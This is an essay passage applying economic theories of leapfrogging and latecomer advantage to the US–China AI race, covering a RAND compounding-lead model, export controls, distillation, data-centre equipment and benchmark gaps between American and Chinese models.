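Brezis, Krugman and Tsiddon (1993), in *Leapfrogging in International Competition*, modelled a case where the follower adopts something better first. Their leader has no old plant, since labour is the only input, but its experience holds it back.

The model has two countries, called Britain and America, that can each make food or manufactures. Workers get better at manufacturing the more their country has produced, but the improvement slows as a method matures, and one country's experience does not help the other. Britain starts ahead and makes all the manufactures, so it learns more and its lead grows. If 60% of the world's spending goes on manufactures, British wages settle at 1.5 times American wages.

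Then a new method appears. Suppose a British worker makes 12 units a day with the old method, and a beginner in either country makes 9 with the new one. At a British wage of 1.5, the old method costs 0.125 a unit and the new one 0.167, so British firms sensibly keep the old method. An American firm pays a wage of 1, so the new method costs it only 0.111 a unit and it can undersell the British. With experience, American workers reach, say, 20 units a day, while British workers, near the limit of the old method, reach only 13. A British firm that switched now would still start at 9 units a day.

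Overtaking in this way requires four conditions. The new method must at first look worse to experienced producers, and their experience must be of little use with it. Wages must differ enough to make the new method worthwhile for the follower. The new method must also eventually prove much better than the old one. If any of these conditions fails, the leader either also adopts the new method or has no reason to regret ignoring it.

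Britain as a whole does badly here even though no British firm makes a mistake. Each firm's learning benefits all the others, so none has a reason to accept early losses to gain experience. Brezis and colleagues note that a well-informed government might do well to subsidise the new method. A single firm that kept the benefit of its own learning would have a similar motive to start early.

The model's assumption that experience stays within a country conflicts most with Veblen's argument, in which countries that are behind can easily borrow knowledge. In this model, practical know-how must stay with the new leader, or the old leader could copy it and soon recover. Both assumptions can hold for different kinds of knowledge, but anyone who combines the two arguments has to say which kind matters.

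The model fits Britain's overtaking of the Dutch much better than America's overtaking of Britain. Brezis and colleagues cite Maddison's estimates that Dutch income per person was about 50% higher than British income in 1700 and about 12% lower by 1820. The Dutch had prospered from shipping, banking and trade, and left cotton spinning to the lower-paid English. The model calls its two countries Britain and America, but American workers were scarce and already earned more than British ones in the nineteenth century, so low wages cannot explain why American firms took up new methods.

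### When a small lead compounds

A lead can also feed on itself. Sytsma (2026), in *Decisive Economic Advantage*, a report published in February by the American research organisation RAND, modelled this for artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can perform every task a human can. Two economic blocs compete, and three gaps between them change over time:

- The **technology gap** changes by a temporary head start, plus a times the technology gap, plus b times the deployment gap.
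- The **deployment gap**, which measures how much more work AI does in the leader's economy, changes by a head start, plus c times the technology gap, minus a share that fades each year. If the leader lacks the hardware for its plans, the growth slows.
- The **hardware gap** changes by a head start, plus a small multiple of the income gap, minus a share that fades each year.

If a is negative and b is zero, the first line has the same form as the copying model, with λ equal to −a. But Sytsma's head start lasts only 3 to 24 months, so the gap shrinks to zero instead of settling at a constant size.

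A lead can compound in three ways. If a is positive, better AI speeds up the leader's own AI research by more than copying helps the follower, and the technology gap widens by itself. If a is negative, the lead can still grow through use, because deployment yields experience, which improves the AI and leads to more deployment. With ample hardware, this happens when b times c exceeds the rate at which the technology gap fades times the rate at which the deployment gap fades. In one of Sytsma's examples, b times c is 0.005 and the product of the fading rates is 0.0625, so the lead disappears. In another, the values are 0.81 and 0.04, so the lead grows. Third, the leader can spend its extra income on hardware that the follower cannot afford.

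Sytsma ran the model 4,000 times, simulating twenty years in each run and drawing most of the values at random from wide ranges. In about a fifth of the runs, the early lead faded. In about half, the leader ended up with at least a hundred times the follower's income. In the rest, the gap was still growing after twenty years, but the leader's income was on average only about 30% higher than the follower's.

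These proportions depend on the ranges Sytsma chose, especially the range for a, so they are not probabilities. That range runs from −0.30 to 0.50 with every value equally likely, so about five-eighths of the runs began with a self-reinforcing technology gap. Those runs produced 96% of the hundredfold gaps. Of the roughly 1,500 runs in which a was negative, only 82 (about one in eighteen) reached a hundredfold gap, nearly all through spending on hardware.

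The sign of a matters so much because its effects accumulate. If we ignore the other feedbacks, a leader that starts ahead by a factor of 1.65 will be ahead after five years by a factor of 1.28 if a is −0.14, and by a factor of more than 400 if a is 0.5.

No historical record supports a value as high as 0.5. Sytsma started with an estimate of how much automated research might speed up software progress, then assumed that half of this progress matters for overall quality and that a quarter of the speed-up survives copying by rivals. But how much survives copying is close to the question the model is meant to answer. The calculation also yields a fixed amount of extra growth per year, whereas in the model, a multiplies the gap, so the leader's extra growth keeps rising as it pulls away. Sytsma acknowledges that if catch-up efforts became stronger as the gap widened, the gap could become very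 large but stay finite instead of growing forever.

The simulations show which assumptions lead to which outcome, but not whether *a* is positive for any real developer. That depends on how much AI speeds up the developer's own research and how quickly rivals learn the results.

Neither outcome includes overtaking. Every link between the three gaps favours whichever bloc is ahead, so a follower that starts behind in all three can at best catch up. Sytsma's model includes neither a penalty for building early nor a new technology that the leader has reason to pass over, and the follower would need at least one of these to overtake.

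## Evidence from AI companies and countries

The leading AI companies are mostly American, chiefly OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. Their closest followers are mostly Chinese, including DeepSeek, Moonshot and Zhipu. Many writers think the followers could win, but few of them give Veblen's reasons.

### Arguments about who will come out ahead

The management scholar Gautam Mukunda thinks the leaders may spend vast sums and lose the market anyway. In a February 2026 Bloomberg column, reprinted by Advisor Perspectives (2026), he applied Clayton Christensen's theory of how good companies fail. Christensen argued that successful firms improve their products for their most demanding customers until other customers are paying for more than they need, and cheaper producers then win those customers. Mukunda noted that OpenAI had pledged to spend $1.4 trillion on data centres and expected to lose $115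 billion through 2029. The cost of a given level of AI performance was falling five- to tenfold a year, so a company selling last year's capability could charge far less.

Mukunda's argument is about the cost of inventing, which a leader bears every year it stays in front, however new its equipment. Veblen's penalty comes instead from equipment and arrangements chosen long before. Mukunda's followers could also take most of the customers while their models stayed a year behind, so they would overtake the leaders in sales but not in technology. *Hyperscalers could end up resembling airlines* (Ma, 2026) quotes a sceptic who expects high costs and thin margins for the big spenders. But airlines that started late have thin margins too, so this isn't a penalty for being first either. So far the spending has brought in revenue. Fortune (2026) reported in August that quarterly cloud sales had grown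 by 32% at Microsoft, 37% at Amazon and 82% at Google.

India's Economic Survey, the government's annual report on the economy, comes closer to Veblen's idea. In *Evolution of the AI Ecosystem in India*, it argues that early adopters who expanded when capital was abundant are now "locked into" an energy-hungry system with growing financial commitments. It says India can learn from them and recommends small models built for particular uses. The survey does not show that the early adopters want to change and cannot, which a penalty requires. In a reply, Kapoor and Saad accept that starting late helped India see the problem but argue that the delay now limits its AI development. The survey's simulation of Indian data centres over ten years gives their argument some support, because a shortage of chips was the main obstacle even when finance was plentiful.

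Few writers explicitly apply the older theories about latecomers to AI. Yu, Huang and Huang (2026) do so in *Paradigm reconstruction and China's experience of the latecomer advantage*, arguing that the traditional latecomer advantage is eroding. They advise latecomer countries to develop core technologies themselves and to compete in different areas from the leader.

Others expect leads to grow, because AI now helps to build AI. In the scenario *AI 2027*, by Daniel Kokotajlo, Scott Alexander and others, the leading company's AI makes its research ten times faster. American policy circles adopted the idea that whoever reached human-level AI first would stay dominant, according to *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race*, published by the news site Transformer. Graylin, in *Misdiagnosing the U.S.–China AI Race*, doubts that this idea is a sound basis for strategy.

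Recent evidence supports a milder effect. In November 2026 METR, a group that evaluates AI systems, estimated that Anthropic was making progress about twice as fast as its historical rate, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) calculated that AI itself accounted for a speed-up of about 1.7 times. They forecast that AI able to replace a company's human researchers would probably arrive in 2027. In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, Cotra (2026) concluded from METR's report that Anthropic had already crossed its own threshold for "dramatic acceleration".

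A leader that speeds up may not get further ahead in time. In the copying model, faster growth raises the leader's level relative to the follower's, but the follower's delay lengthens only if copying becomes harder. Lifland and colleagues think China could probably steal the training recipe for the leader's system, and perhaps the model itself.

### Whether early equipment holds AI leaders back

AI chips go out of date much faster than railways did. In their annual reports for 2024, Amazon cut the assumed life of some of its servers from six years to five, citing the pace of change in AI, and Meta raised its estimate for most of its servers to five and a half years. Amazon assumed its buildings would last up to forty years. These are accounting estimates, and a chip can earn money for as long as customers pay more than it costs to run. But an owner who has to replace chips every five or six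 years buys them on much the same terms as a newcomer, so only the buildings and power supply are likely to cause a lasting penalty.

A data centre is a good example of interrelated equipment because its chips, cooling and power supply have to suit one another. Nvidia's GB200 NVL72, a cabinet of 72 AI chips, draws about 120 kilowatts and needs liquid cooling. Many older halls have air cooling designed for cabinets that draw around a tenth as much. An operator can add pipes, pumps and heavier electrical gear to an old hall, or put fewer cabinets in it. Either choice brings costs that the builder of a new hall avoids, which is the same problem as with the short railway siding.

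One company often owns or controls a data hall and most of what is in it. In December 2022 Meta stopped work on two data-centre buildings in Odense, Denmark, because it was changing to a design that suited AI. It lost some of what it had spent, but it didn't need anybody else's agreement, whereas a British railway could not have changed other people's wagons without theirs. Old halls also remain useful for ordinary cloud computing, so their owners need not convert them all.

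Ownership is more divided outside the data centre, and no AI company controls the electricity grid. Bolden writes in *AI's Dirty Secret* that grids need $1.4 trillion of investment. The Carnegie Endowment (2026) estimates that the biggest American technology companies will spend about $670 billion on computing this year, and warns of tightening limits from grid capacity, permits and political opposition.

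These obstacles mostly favour companies that built early, because a company with a grid connection can put better chips on the same site while a newcomer waits for power. Patterson and Mallaby say in the Council on Foreign Relations podcast *The U.S. Is Good at Building AI, but Bad at Using It* that China produces about twice as much electricity as the United States. That may help Chinese developers a great deal, but it is not a result of their having started late.

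Veblen's argument about systems does not fit the models themselves, because a company that trains a better model can usually retire the old one without rebuilding the data centre. Veblen would have called this obsolescence in detail, as when a mill owner buys a faster machine. Customers who have built software around one company's model do find it harder to switch, but that protects the leader.

Followers also use similar chips and model designs. If the design turns out to be poor, they are stuck with it too, as Germany was with the track gauge. OODA Loop summarises an opinion column arguing that the industry's bet on language models leaves it vulnerable to a new approach. One candidate is "world models", which learn how physical reality behaves. Asialink's *Why China can't win the AI-led industrial revolution* describes the race to build them as still in its early stages. But followers can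 leapfrog a leader only if it has reason to pass over the new method, and the leaders can afford to try several methods. Google DeepMind, for example, already builds world models.

### How quickly followers can borrow

Of Veblen's conditions, AI best meets the one that followers can easily borrow the leader's technology. In 2017 Google researchers published the transformer, the design behind nearly all current language models, in a paper any rival could read. Followers can also start from open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone may download and run. The research group Epoch AI found that since January 2026 the best open-weight models had trailed the best closed models by four months on average.

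Distillation lets a follower learn from a closed model as well. The follower sends the model many questions and trains its own model to imitate the answers. In Mallaby's example, an American company pays many experts with doctorates to help train a model in materials science, and a follower gets much of the benefit by questioning the finished model.

It is hard to say how much distillation has helped Chinese developers. Mallaby thinks it may let them get far more out of each dollar they spend than American companies do. But a follower also needs skilled people to make use of what it copies. This is Abramovitz's social capability, which distillation cannot supply. World Economic Forum (2025) traces China's progress to most of a decade of preparation, including a national plan in 2017. Patterson and Mallaby cite an estimate that 37% of the world's top AI researchers work in Chinese organisations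 and 32% in American ones.

A follower can distil a model only if it has access to it. If the leading companies kept their best models for internal use, followers would have to rely on published research, recruitment or theft. Theft may be feasible. Schneider and Mittelsteadt's *The Key To Winning The Global AI Race* (2023) quotes Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, as saying that his company could not stop a state that made stealing its model a top priority.

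### How export controls change the argument

In AI, machines may be harder to acquire than know-how, whereas Veblen thought machines were easy to make and know-how was slow to acquire. Schneider and Mittelsteadt argued that rivals can learn an algorithm far more easily than precision manufacturing. The United States also restricts exports of the most advanced chips to China. A Chinese researcher can read about a new method on the day it comes out but may not be able to buy the hardware to use it at full scale.

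Veblen argued that Germany's advantage as a follower was its newer equipment, but under export controls China, the follower in AI, has the worse equipment. Mallaby puts this year's private spending on AI equipment at $700–800 billion in the United States and just over $150 billion in China, with perhaps another $60 billion from the Chinese government. American private spending is therefore more than three times China's private and government spending combined.

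In 2023 Schneider and Mittelsteadt considered the export controls porous and thought China might be a year or two from making chips roughly competitive with Nvidia's. That estimate was probably too optimistic. Ahmed (2026), in *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*, still named export controls and a crackdown on distillation as reasons Chinese models might fall up to nine months behind.

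The controls could eventually help the followers. *China narrows the AI gap with the US to a record-low 6%* (2026) reports that analysts at Bloomberg Intelligence contrast American companies' heavy use of Nvidia chips with the leaner methods of Chinese firms. If Chinese companies have to build their own system of chips and software, they will have less reason to protect the American one, and they might adopt something that American companies are slow to take up because they have invested so much in Nvidia's system. This is the closest AI comes to the conditions for leapfrogging, but the Chinese system would also have to become better than the American one, and so far it is mainly a substitute.

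### How far behind the followers are

Epoch AI combines results from many tests into a single score, the Epoch Capabilities Index. Epoch AI found that since 2023 Chinese models had trailed American ones by seven months on average, and that the gap had ranged from four to 14 months. Every model at the frontier in that period was American.

The gap sounds much smaller as a percentage. Stanford's AI Index said it had "effectively closed", according to Business Today (2026), with Anthropic's best model 2.7% ahead in March. Bloomberg Intelligence put the gap at 6% in June, and China Daily's *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026) gave about 3% in October. These figures can be consistent with a delay of several months. On Epoch's index, open-weight models trailed closed ones by an average of eight points in 2026, when the delay was four months. Eight points is only about 5% of the 152 that OpenAI's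 GPT-5.2 Pro scores.

The AI Index and Epoch disagree about who has led. The AI Index reports that American and Chinese models have traded the lead several times since early 2025. The disagreement may come from different tests, since a model can lead at one task without having the best overall score. Zhipu's GLM-5.2, for instance, reached the top of a global ranking for coding by AI agents.

Even on one index, the length of the delay depends on the method. New models come out weeks or months apart, so there is rarely an earlier American model with the same score as the Chinese one. In *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, scaling01 explains that comparing the Chinese model with the next model above or below gives a delay that is too long or too short, and prefers to fit smooth trend lines. The choice of method could change the delay by about three months. According to Epoch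 AI, the frontier has risen by about 14 points a year since September 2024, and at that rate eight points would take about seven months, not four. Either the frontier moved faster in 2026, at around 24 points a year, or the two methods give different answers.

All these comparisons rely on tests that leave out much of what makes a model useful at work, and developers can train models to do well on the kinds of question the tests contain. The comparisons also cover only models that outsiders can try, so they miss any stronger models that companies in either country have not released.

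### Turnover among the leading companies

Individual companies have lost the lead more often than the United States has. Google published the transformer, but OpenAI used it to build ChatGPT, released in November 2022. OpenAI's o1 set a record on Epoch's index in December 2024, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro passed it on 31 March 2025, and OpenAI's o3 passed Gemini 16 days later. Business Today reported that by March 2026 the leading model in Stanford's AI Index came from Anthropic.

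These companies have overtaken one another, but they are better described as rival pioneers than as latecomers with newer equipment. OpenAI was founded in 2015, before the transformer was invented, and trained its models in Microsoft's data centres. Former OpenAI staff founded Anthropic in 2021 and brought their experience with them. Anthropic rents much of its computing power from Amazon and Google. Google may have been slow to release a chatbot because it had a profitable search business to protect, which would fit Veblen's remarks about business habits. But it returned to the top of Epoch's index in less than two and a half years, so the habit cannot have been very hard to change.

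Noahpinion, an economics blog, warns that OpenAI could lose its market, as the early leaders Yahoo, BlackBerry and Studebaker did. These examples were chosen by their outcome, which is the fault De Long found in Baumol's choice of countries. A fair count would also include early leaders that stayed ahead, such as Amazon in online shopping.

The AI record is too short to test Veblen's argument properly. He was writing about equipment that had been in place for decades, whereas companies have installed most of their AI equipment since 2022. Any penalty they are building up has hardly had time to appear.

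### Whether wide use matters more than being first

Overtaking could also happen among the users of AI. The political scientist Jeffrey Ding argues that countries rise more by spreading a new technology through many industries than by inventing it. In Stanford HAI's *What Previous Industrial Revolutions Can Reveal about the U.S.-China Race* (2022), he pointed to machine tools between 1870 and 1914. Britain, France and Germany were more advanced scientifically, but the United States trained more mechanical engineers than Britain and connected them with industry better than Germany did. In Broadberry's figures, manufacturing plays a smaller part in America's rise, so the example may be weaker evidence than Ding suggests.

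China's government appears to be making a similar bet. CSIS's *Hedged Bets on the U.S.-China AI Race* describes a strategy of cheap models tailored to particular industries, which could raise productivity even if China's best models lag. But an article in the China Leadership Monitor presents evidence that China faces significant barriers to spreading AI across its economy. Ding also considers China weaker than the United States at this, according to Fang and Zhang's *Reconceptualizing Technological Leadership* (2025).

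Patterson and Mallaby report that the United States came 24th in a Microsoft ranking of countries by AI use, far behind the United Arab Emirates and Singapore. They also cite an Ipsos poll from early 2025 in which people in China were the most hopeful about what AI would do for their economy, while Americans were the second most negative, after Canadians. The poll does not show that Chinese firms use AI more or get more out of it.

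Using AI somewhere in a business is also different from reorganising the business around it. In a McKinsey survey cited by India's Economic Survey, 88% of organisations used AI in at least one part of their business in 2025, but only 7% of those had fully deployed it. Mallaby suggests that a programmer with an AI assistant may write twice as much code, but if managers approve it at the old pace, the company's output might rise by only a tenth.

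Interrelatedness also affects office procedures, as it did railway sidings, and this may be where a penalty of Veblen's kind is most likely. A new firm can arrange its work around AI from the start, while an old one has to change many jobs at once. But that penalty would fall on businesses with long-established ways of working, whether or not their country was the first to build advanced AI.
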